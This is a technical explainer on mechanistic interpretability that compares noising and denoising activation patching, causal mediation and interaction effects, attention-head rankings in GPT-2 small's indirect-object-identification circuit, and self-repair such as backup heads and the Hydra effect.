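$$f(x,y) = \alpha x + \beta y + \gamma xy$$

Denoising gives single effects of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, while noising gives $\alpha + \gamma$ and $\beta + \gamma$. The joint effect is $\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ in both cases, so the cross-interaction is $+\gamma$ for denoising and $-\gamma$ for noising. An AND gate has $\alpha = \beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, an OR gate has $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, and an ADDER has $\gamma = 0$. Real pairs can lie anywhere between these cases.

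Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures can appear in transformers as serial dependence, such as a later head that relies on an earlier one, and OR structures as redundant backup heads. The comparison with serial dependence holds for noising but not always for denoising. In a pure chain, where A affects the output only through B, noising either component breaks the chain, as in an AND gate. But denoising A restores the output, because B then recomputes its activation from a clean input, so the chain looks like an OR gate under denoising. It behaves like an AND gate under both noising and denoising only if B also needs another input that is still corrupted.

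Their example of an AND gate is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects both words.

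Suppose the neuron's output contributes 1 to the metric. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of "Peace" alone then lowers the metric by 1, and so does noising all three together. The individual scores add up to 3 instead of 1 for two reasons. The head and the embedding are inputs to an AND gate, so noising either one removes the gate's whole output. Each also acts through the neuron, so its score counts the same effect as the neuron's score.

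### The same inputs can form either gate

A gate can vary with the model's activations. Suppose two S-inhibition heads each add 4 to the lead that "Mary" has over "John" in a name mover's attention score. If these two names are the only positions, the attention weight on "Mary" is $1/(1+e^{-\text{lead}})$. The heads' contributions to the score add exactly, but their effects on the weight depend on the lead's starting value.

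| Lead with both heads corrupted | Weight with neither, one or both heads clean | Drop from noising one | Drop from noising both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12, 0.88, 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.88 | +0.64 |
| −6 | 0.002, 0.12, 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.88 | −0.64 |

In the first row, one head is nearly enough, so the pair resembles an OR gate. In the second row, the name mover needs both heads, so the pair resembles an AND gate. The starting lead can vary from prompt to prompt, so the same two heads might resemble an OR gate on one prompt and an AND gate on another.

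The same curve relates log-odds to probability, but here it is inside the model, so measuring the output in log-odds does not remove the interaction.

### Looking for gates in GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues used the difference between noising and denoising to classify edges in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They built one circuit by noising and another of about the same size by denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as AND edges, edges found only by denoising as OR edges, and edges found by both as ADDER edges. The sizes have to match because a larger noising circuit would include some ADDER edges that theGPT-2 denoising circuit was too small to include, and these would be misclassified as AND edges.

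They then removed one or two edges of the same type into the same component, 30 times for each receiving component, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

The results fit the three gates, though the result for single OR edges partly follows from the definition, since an edge counts as OR only if noising failed to identify it. The comparison between one and two AND edges is better evidence. The result for ADDER edges doesn't show that their effects add, because the metric was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small changes, this grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits, so two equal and independent shifts in the same direction would produce about four times the divergence of one.

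The roles of the components make the classification more plausible. In the IOI circuits recovered with ACDC, AND gates typically combined inputs from groups of heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combined inputs from the same group.

ACDC keeps its earlier removals in place as it tests each component, so it can find part of an OR gate. When it corrupts the first input, the output doesn't change, so it leaves that input corrupted. The output now depends on the second input, so ACDC keeps it. The search order determines which input is kept. The resulting circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour, but if you remove that circuit from the model, the other input still turns the gate on. Attribution patching in the noising direction misses both inputs, because the gradient for each is zero while the other is on.

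### Causal mediation analysis

Noising and denoising give different scores for a gate because they measure different quantities. Statisticians had defined both quantities long before anyone patched a language model, in work on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Robins and Greenland gave an account in 1992 that applies to non-linear models. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) extended the approach to effects along any chosen set of paths.

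Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is the effect the drug would have if the patient took only as much aspirin as they would without treatment. They would take none, so this effect is 0. The natural indirect effect, in Pearl's definition, is the effect of giving the patient the aspirin they would have taken with the drug, but without the drug itself. This is also 0. The drug and aspirin together cure the patient, so the total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects sum to 0.

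Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of switching the treatment on equals the indirect effect of switching it on minus the direct effect of switching it off. For this patient, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect of withdrawing the drug while the aspirin continues is −1, so the total is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model, the direct effects of switching on and switching off have the same size and opposite signs, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects of switching on.

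In a language model, the treatment is the use of the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one, the mediator is the component $M$, and the outcome is the logit difference. Four runs cover every combination:

| Run | Prompt | Activation of $M$ | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | clean | $Y_{\text{clean}}$ |
| noised | clean | corrupted | $Y_{\text{noised}}$ |
| denoised | corrupted | clean | $Y_{\text{denoised}}$ |
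| corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | $Y_{\text{corr}}$ |

Pearl points out that a doctor would have to test the same patient both with and without treatment to know what aspirin dose to hold fixed. But a researcher can run the model as often as needed, and so can measure all four outcomes for every prompt pair.

### What noising adds to denoising

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use these four outcomes to separate a noising effect into two parts. The denoising effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is what the component's clean activation achieves while everything around it is corrupted. The remainder is the mediated interaction (INT):

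$$E(M) = \text{PIE}(M) + \text{INT}(M)$$

$$\text{PIE}(M) = Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corr}}$$

$$\text{INT}(M) = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} + Y_{\text{corr}}$$

The mediated interaction is positive if the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt, and negative if its effect is smaller in that case, for instance because other components already do the same job. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* expresses statistician Tyler VanderWeele's mediated interaction as the same combination of four outcomes.

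The total effect of the prompt has a third part, the pure direct effect (PDE), which equals $Y_{\text{noised}} - Y_{\text{corr}}$. It measures what the clean prompt achieves without the component's clean activation:

$$Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corr}} = \text{PIE}(M) + \text{PDE}(M) + \text{INT}(M)$$

"Direct" means something different here than it does for component scores. The pure direct effect is the prompt's effect on the output that does not pass through the component.

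"Natural indirect effect" is ambiguous too. Pearl's version keeps the treatment off, which corresponds to denoising. VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treatment on, which corresponds to noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele's usage.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give medical examples of mediated interaction and pure mediation. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the damage heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the effect is entirely mediated interaction. High radiation exposure can permanently damage the gonads, which causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so this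 effect is pure mediation.

They argue against treating mediated interaction as a statistical nuisance, since it can reflect a real biological process. Similarly, a noising effect that includes mediated interaction correctly measures what the model loses when a researcher corrupts one component in an otherwise clean run. But it would be wrong to assume the component contributes that amount regardless of what the rest of the model is doing.

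### The route around every component

Mediated interaction requires a second route from the prompt to the output. The residual stream always provides one, because patching a component changes only its own term in the stream's running sum, and the other terms still come from the original prompt.

The route around an attention head consists of the incoming residual stream and the outputs of the other heads in its layer. The route around an MLP layer that follows attention is the residual stream that the MLP receives. Some models, such as Pythia, run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the route around a head also includes the output of the MLP in its layer.

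Later layers receive the patched term and the bypass together. When a researcher noises a name mover, for example, the residual stream around it still carries the clean outputs of every earlier head. If later layers respond non-linearly to this mixture, there is no uniquely correct way to divide the result between the component and the bypass.

### How large can mediated interaction be?

Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and let $\delta_B$ be the change in everything that bypasses it. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into a logit difference. The stream's values in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram $P$ with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$.

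The noising effect is the change in $\Psi$ along one side of the parallelogram, where the component switches while the bypass is clean. The denoising effect is the change along the opposite side, where the bypass is corrupted. The two differ only if the slope of $\Psi$ in the direction $\delta_M$ changes between these sides, which requires curvature. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

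Here $\bar{H}$ stands for the second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram. The formula resembles the second-order cross term that a gradient-based estimate leaves out, but it is exact, because it uses this average instead of the curvature at one corner. If $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature in any direction at any point of $P$, the interaction can be no larger than the two changes allow:

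$$|\text{INT}| \le \kappa \, \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\|$$

The product $f = xy$, where $x$ is the component and $y$ is its bypass, reaches the bound. If both go from 0 to 1, the two changes have size 1 and the curvature is 1, so the mediated interaction is 1. If both go from 0.5 to 1, each change is half as large and the interaction falls to 0.25.

Mediated interaction vanishes if the component or its bypass does not change between the prompts. Suppose the corrupted prompt for the Nobel example replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace". Then only the head's output changes at the position of "Peace". Noising and denoising the head both give an effect of 1, so the AND gate looks like a single component acting alone.

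The interaction is also zero if the effects of the component and the bypass add, as they always do when $\Psi$ is linear apart from a constant. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average. The bound doesn't apply to functions with sharp corners, where the second derivative doesn't exist, but the conditions for zero interaction still apply.

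Small changes to the prompt can make the interaction negligible. Vig and colleagues found in 2020 that noising and denoising gave almost the same results for attention heads on a gender-bias task, and they assumed there was no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the similar results to the corruption, which swapped only one pronoun and so changed the activations very little.

Component effects often add with almost no interaction in transformers compiled with Tracr, which turns short programs into model weights. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs and found that in 99 of them, the mediated interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Compiled models are a common benchmark for circuit-finding methods because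 their true circuits are known, but a method that succeeds on them may have been tested on almost none of the interactions in a trained language model.

The four runs measure mediated interaction directly, without the bound. The clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component, so each further component requires two more runs. The bound is more useful for judging when rankings by noising and denoising are likely to agree.

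### Interactions within a set

Mediated interaction concerns one component and everything around it. A joint effect also involves the interactions among the components that a researcher patches together. The cross-interaction of a set $T$ with two or more members is

$$\text{xINT}(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, E(R)$$

with $E(\varnothing) = 0$. For two components, this is the joint effect minus the two single effects, as before. For three, it is the part of the joint effect left over after the single effects and all three pairwise cross-interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that for any set $S$ of components,

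$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} E(i) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{xINT}(T)$$

Set additivity therefore holds for $S$ exactly when the second sum is zero. The identity holds for any model, because each cross-interaction is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the terms for smaller sets. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict anything until we have measured the cross-interactions. A set of 26 components, the size of the IOI circuit, has 325 pairs and more than 67 million subsets of two or more.

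Testing pairs of components can miss interactions among three or more. Suppose any one of three components is sufficient for the output. Noising one or two of them does not change the output, so every single effect and every pairwise cross-interaction is zero. Noising all three has an effect of 1, all of which is a three-way cross-interaction.

Splitting each single effect into its pure and interactive parts gives the full statement:

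$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \text{PIE}(i) + \sum_{i \in S} \text{INT}(i) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{xINT}(T)$$

For the two-component examples, noising both gives

| Structure | PIE of A and B | INT of A and B | xINT | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A, output A + B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 | 2 |
| AND | 0, 0 | +1, +1 | −1 | 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | +1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |

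In both the AND gate and the OR gate, the two kinds of interaction have opposite signs. Each input of an AND gate has a larger effect when its partner is clean, so its mediated interaction is positive. Once one input is noised, noising the other has no further effect, so the cross-interaction is negative. More generally, if two parallel components carry all the relevant differences between the prompts, each one is the other's entire bypass, and the cross-interaction equals minus the mediated interaction.

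That rule fails for the copying example, where the mediated interaction is zero and the cross-interaction is −1. Denoising A in the corrupted run lets B recompute its output from the clean value of A, while noising B in the clean run holds B at its corrupted value. Both procedures leave A clean and B corrupted in the parallel gates, but only the second does in the chain. The single effects therefore may not add even when every component's mediated interaction is zero.

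A component's interactions with different partners can also cancel. Suppose the output is the sum of two gates, (A AND B) and (A OR D). Noising A lowers the output by 1 and denoising it raises the output by 1, so its mediated interaction is zero. But its cross-interaction is −1 with B and +1 with D. The single effects of A and B sum to 2, although noising both lowers the output by only 1. The single effects of A and D sum to 1, but noising both lowers the output by 2.

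## What do interactions do to the ranking of components in a real circuit?

Interactions can put the same component near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another. In the IOI circuit, the name mover L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising, and another name mover ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising. The heads that detect the repeated name rank higher by noising than by denoising. Interactions also affect sets of heads, so that corrupting every head in GPT-2 small does less damage than corrupting only the 26 in the circuit.

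### Causes that single removals miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) described the underlying problem before anyone had measured it this way. Most interpretability methods treat a component as a cause if changing it changes the output. In an example Mueller takes from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. If either one had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by this test neither throw is a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed.

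Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption and argues that ablating one component at a time reveals the first cause but not the backup. However, it reveals the first cause only if the backup doesn't make up for the whole loss, which Heimersheim and Nanda say seems to be the usual case.

One reply is that neural networks are continuous, so even a redundant component should have a small measurable effect. Mueller answers that researchers usually keep only the components above some threshold, which turns graded scores into a yes-or-no decision about whether to keep each one. He also argues that a few misses can matter, because if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the misses will be concentrated there. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where several causes of one effect generally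 add together.

A component can also matter to another component without measurably affecting the output. Similarly, a hiker who ducks to avoid a rolling boulder survives because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller tested this in the small model Pythia 70M, where a previously identified circuit contained a feature for continuing number sequences but nothing that fed into it. When he scored components by their effect on that feature instead of on the output, he found detectors for individual numbers and for lists of numbers.

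### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who include Mueller, compared the noising and denoising rankings of all attention heads in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They ran every patch instead of estimating it from gradients, so approximation error plays no part. The rank correlations for GPT-2 small were:

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
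|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | a gender-related word | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (years) | the year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | three unrelated names replace the original ones | 0.509 |

The correlations for the last two tasks were even lower in larger models. On greater-than, GPT-2 XL's two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10, and on IOI, GPT-2 medium's had one of 0.15.

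They argue that rankings agree when the clean and corrupted prompts are close in meaning, because the activations then change less and mediated interactions are smaller. The two IOI rows are the best evidence for this, since they share a model and a task. In a separate test on six IOI heads, they moved each head's patched activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

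Similarity of the prompts is probably not the whole explanation. The greater-than corruption changes only one number and the agreement task changes only one word, yet the correlation is 0.513 for greater-than and 0.996 for agreement. The curvature of the later computation also matters, and it can differ between tasks. In addition, a rank correlation weights every head equally, including the many that hardly matter, so a low value could come mostly from changes in the order of unimportant heads. In the IOI circuit, at least, important heads change rank too.

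### Which heads change places

The detailed IOI scores are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt keeps the sentence template but has three new names.

| Head | Group | Denoising score (rank) | Noising score (rank) | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
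| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Denoising L9H9 has a large effect because it inserts an output that already favours "Mary" into a run where little else does. When L9H9 is noised in the clean run, the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. L9H6 is a more serious case, because noising it improves the model's performance by 0.473 on average. A researcher who noised one head at a time and kept only those whose noising hurt performance would discard L9H6, even though it can raise the logit difference by more than 1 on its own.

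The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the reverse pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. This is because these heads can help only if the right name is also present, and the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring the signal for a repeated name may steer the name movers away from one position, but it gives them no "Mary" to copy.

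In the published scores, the top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 by denoising include 14. Together, the two lists include 23 of the circuit's heads. The missing three are the two negative name movers and the backup head L11H2. All three lower performance and rank in the last four places in both lists of scores. Ranking by absolute size would easily recover them, and L10H7 would then rank first by noising.

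These results are averages over prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so the heads could rank quite differently on a single prompt.

### Interactions between particular heads

A head's mediated interaction combines its relations with everything around it, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues separated these by measuring cross-interactions between particular heads and groups. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative cross-interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, which fits the circuit's serial structure.

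The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover had positive cross-interactions, from 0.112 to 0.630. The sign is positive because corrupting the S-inhibition head reduces the harm done by the negative name mover. With L8H6 corrupted, noising L10H7 improves performance by only 0.62 instead of 1.25, and for the other negative name mover, L11H10, the improvement falls from 0.83 to 0.41. This is probably because negative name movers lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads direct that attention towards "Mary". L10H7's effect also depends on the three name movers, and when all three are corrupted, L10H7 helps the model, with an effect of +0.27.

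The induction heads and the negative name movers therefore both have positive mediated interactions, although their cross-interactions with the same S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. The sign of a head's mediated interaction can't distinguish between the two relationships.

It can also mislead about backups. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four have negative mediated interactions. Three of them (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have nearly the same effect with or without the name movers, although one might expect them to matter more once the name movers are gone. Their cross-interactions with the name mover group are at most 0.02 in size. The fourth, L10H6, gains 0.10 when the name movers are gone.

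Some backup heads that look less like name movers respond more strongly when the name movers are corrupted. The effect of L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 changes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (+0.24), even though its mediated interaction is only 0.002.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the original study. Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their direct effect after removing the name movers, not by how much that effect had grown, so a head that was already contributing could qualify. They also replaced activations with averages and measured direct effects, while the newer scores use individual corrupted prompts and total effects. Still, "backup" is a doubtful description of what at least three of these heads do.

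The early MLP layers in the greater-than task show a similar mixture. Hanna and colleagues had described them as mostly a chain, in which each layer relies on earlier ones. A pure chain would give negative cross-interactions, and MLP0 does have them with each of the next three layers, from −0.286 to −0.391. But MLP2 has positive interactions with both MLP1 and MLP3, which suggests that MLP2 partly compensates for those layers, and this can't be seen from single-layer scores.

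### Corrupting the circuit or the whole model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues next corrupted whole sets of heads on the same 1,000 prompt pairs:

| Heads corrupted | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| all 144 heads | 3.68 |

The first two drops sum to 6.19, but corrupting all the heads lowers the logit difference by only 3.68. The cross-interaction between the two sets, calculated before rounding, is −2.52. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted, so in the second case these heads were pushing the model towards the wrong name.

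If the clean logit difference on these prompts is near the usual 3.56, corrupting every head would leave the model with almost no preference between the names, while corrupting only the circuit would leave it preferring the wrong name by about 1.2. Corrupting only the circuit did more damage than corrupting every head on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the reversal is not due to a few unusual prompts.

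Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had found a similar effect when removing edges instead of heads. On both IOI and greater-than, removing the complete model did less damage than removing the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that damage from removal was not enough to judge a circuit and was sensitive to artefacts of the dataset.

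The single noising effects of the circuit's 26 heads sum to 5.66, about 19% above their joint effect of 4.75. The sum is this close partly by luck, because the interactions largely cancel. The 36 negative pairs described above contribute −3.49 to the joint effect, and the eight positive pairs contribute +2.62. The sum would probably be less accurate for a set that contained the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them, but no negative name movers.

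### What this means for faithfulness

Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by removing everything outside it and checking how much of the model's performance remains. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the removed heads with averages and measured a drop of 0.46 in the logit difference, so their circuit kept 87% of it. The drop of 1.44 in the newer study measures the same property using activations from individual corrupted prompts, and it makes the circuit look considerably less faithful.

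Either drop is a joint effect of the heads outside the circuit, so the total can be small even when large single effects and cross-interactions cancel each other. For example, Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit without any backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the circuit they considered correct. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as an unsolved problem that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover everything.

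Faithfulness also tests the outside heads only while the circuit is working. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and then compares their performance. The remaining difference between the two is whether the heads outside the circuit, $\bar{C}$, are intact. Writing $F$ for the logit difference, this gives

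$$F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K) = E(\bar{C}) + \text{xINT}(K, \bar{C})$$

where xINT treats $K$ and $\bar{C}$ as two single units. Completeness is thus a test for interactions that faithfulness leaves out. If $K$ is the entire circuit, the newer measurements give 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08.

The IOI circuit passed when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed one functional group at a time. But a greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one by one to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers could not interpret.

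### Benchmarks that contain few interactions

*Tracr* (2023) introduced its compiler partly to provide test cases for interpretability tools, but acknowledged that compiled models are unrealistic in important ways. One is that most of the programs Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested have almost no mediated interaction.

In a compiled model, an interaction can occur only if an operation that reads the patched component's variable also reads something else that differs between the prompts. An operation that checks whether a text has more than three commas reads only one count, so restoring that count has the same effect whatever else changes. If an operation compares the number of commas with the number of full stops, the effect of restoring one count can depend on the other. Of the 129 programs, 30 had some interaction, and even in those, nearly half of the cases where patching a component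 changed the output had none.

Noising and denoising give identical scores when there is no mediated interaction, so a method that uses only noising could score perfectly on a benchmark without mediated interaction and still discard L9H6 in GPT-2 small. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the two compiled circuits matched their models' performance, left no task-related information behind when removed, and contained no unnecessary edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three tests.

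*InterpBench* (2024) is a possible middle ground. It trains 85 transformers to follow the circuits of compiled programs, and one more to follow a simplified IOI circuit. Training could bring back some of the interactions that compilation avoids. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took their 129 programs from this project but measured the compiled versions, so we don't yet know whether the trained versions have more realistic interactions.

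### Choosing a ranking

Noising is the natural way to measure what a working model would lose without a component. It is also the standard method and recovers more of the IOI circuit than denoising does, but it undervalues components that others can compensate for. Denoising gives high scores to the name movers and their closest substitutes, but it misses components that depend on others being active.

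Which components belong in a circuit also depends on the circuit's purpose. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that a circuit meant to reproduce a behaviour needs every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. A circuit whose removal should destroy the behaviour needs only one input to each AND gate but every input to an OR gate. Noising suits the first goal better because it finds whole AND gates, but it can miss an OR gate entirely. Denoising suits the second goal better, but it can miss an AND gate entirely.

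Another way to make the rankings agree is to use very similar prompts, but this hides some components. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the two names, all four induction heads, including L5H5, fall outside the top 26 by noising. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit.

Mueller recommends using both directions and keeping a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or inserting it produces the behaviour. For the IOI circuit, combining the two top-26 lists would give at most 42 candidates, including 23 of the 26 circuit heads. That seems worth one extra run per component, if the researcher also checks for strongly negative scores and then tests the candidates together.

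The same runs also give the mediated interaction, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for reporting it as a finding instead of trying to remove it. A large value indicates that a component's score depends on the prompt or on the rest of the model. Patterns in the interaction's sign and size can also suggest which heads to test as a group, which would help because there are too many possible groups to test them all.

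Their interpretation of those patterns relied on functional groups that Wang and colleagues had already identified, partly by removing several heads at once. The interactions would be much harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread more evenly across its components. Even in the IOI circuit, the mediated interactions alone would have suggested that L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 stand in for the name movers. Only the group test showed that they don't.

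## Why can removing an important component change so little?

Removing a component changes the input to later components, which can respond by making up for much of the loss. This self-repair is the gap between a component's direct and total effects. It can make a head that writes strongly towards the right answer look unimportant when a researcher ablates it.

### How 1.0 becomes 0.3

Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the logit difference directly, and later components restore 0.7 when a researcher removes it. Ablation then gives the head a score of 0.3.

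A later component can restore the 0.7 in two ways. A backup starts writing 0.7 once the head is removed. An eraser writes −0.7 against the head's output while the head is working, and stops once the head is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* calls this second effect anti-erasure.

| | With a backup | With an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, intact | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
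| Head removed | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0 |
| Later component removed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Single effect of the head | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Single effect of the later component | 0 | −0.7 |
| Joint effect | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Cross-interaction | +0.7 | +0.7 |

In both columns, the cross-interaction equals the amount repaired, and this is exact as long as the later component writes straight to the output and nothing else responds. The joint effects differ. Removing the head together with its backup has the full effect of 1.0, so the score of 0.3 badly understates what the two can do together. The head and its eraser added only 0.3 to the intact model, so there the ablation score seems the fairer description and the direct contribution of 1.0 is misleading.

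### Parallel and serial redundancy

Redundancy can be parallel, where several components do the same job at once, or serial, where one component does the job only when another fails. Mueller's example of two people throwing rocks, which arrive either together or one after the other, illustrates the same distinction.

Removing one of two parallel, redundant components can still have a measurable effect. If two heads each add 1 directly to the right answer's logit, removing either lowers that logit by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. The right answer may still rank first after one head is removed, but the scores add when measured in log-odds. Removing one head has no effect only if something downstream needs just one of the two signals, as an OR gate does.

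| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | B's output once A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, both write to the logits | 1 | 1 | 2 | unchanged |
| Parallel, a later component needs only one | 0 | 0 | 1 | unchanged |
| Serial, B replaces all of A | 0 | 0 | 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| Serial, B replaces 70% of A | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | rises from 0 to 0.7 |

The two middle rows have identical removal effects, so ablation scores alone can't distinguish them. A researcher has to look at what B writes before and after the removal of A. (Serial redundancy is not the same as serial overlap, which makes the single effects sum to too much.)

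Serial redundancy requires B to come after A in the model, because otherwise B cannot respond to A's removal. This casts doubt on at least one label in the IOI circuit, "backup name mover" for L9H0. That head is in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so removing them cannot change its output. This fits the finding of Vaidyanathan and colleagues that its effect is nearly the same with or without them.

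### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, when knocking out all three name movers barely lowered the logit difference. They looked for the heads that were now writing the answer directly and found the eight backups.

McGrath and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in a larger model on a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They measured the top answer's logit relative to the average logit, and compared how much it dropped with the layer's direct contribution to it.

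If later layers depend on a layer's output, ablating that layer should lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues found that the drop was smaller for most prompts and layers. To find out why, they measured every later layer's direct contribution again after the ablation. In their example prompts, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer's logit after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

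At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct contribution of 1.0 would therefore have an ablation score of about 0.3, as in the invented example. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between direct contribution and compensation explained 92% of the variance, the best fit of any layer. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers erasing less, so the image of regrowing heads describes the earlier layers better.

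### Repair by normalisation

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of selected tasks. For the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models, it used a million tokens of The Pile, which was also the Pythia models' training data. It replaced each head's output with that head's output on unrelated text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

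Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relationship to how much removing the head hurt the prediction.

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. That model runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP layer comes after these heads, and only the final normalisation can compensate for their removal.

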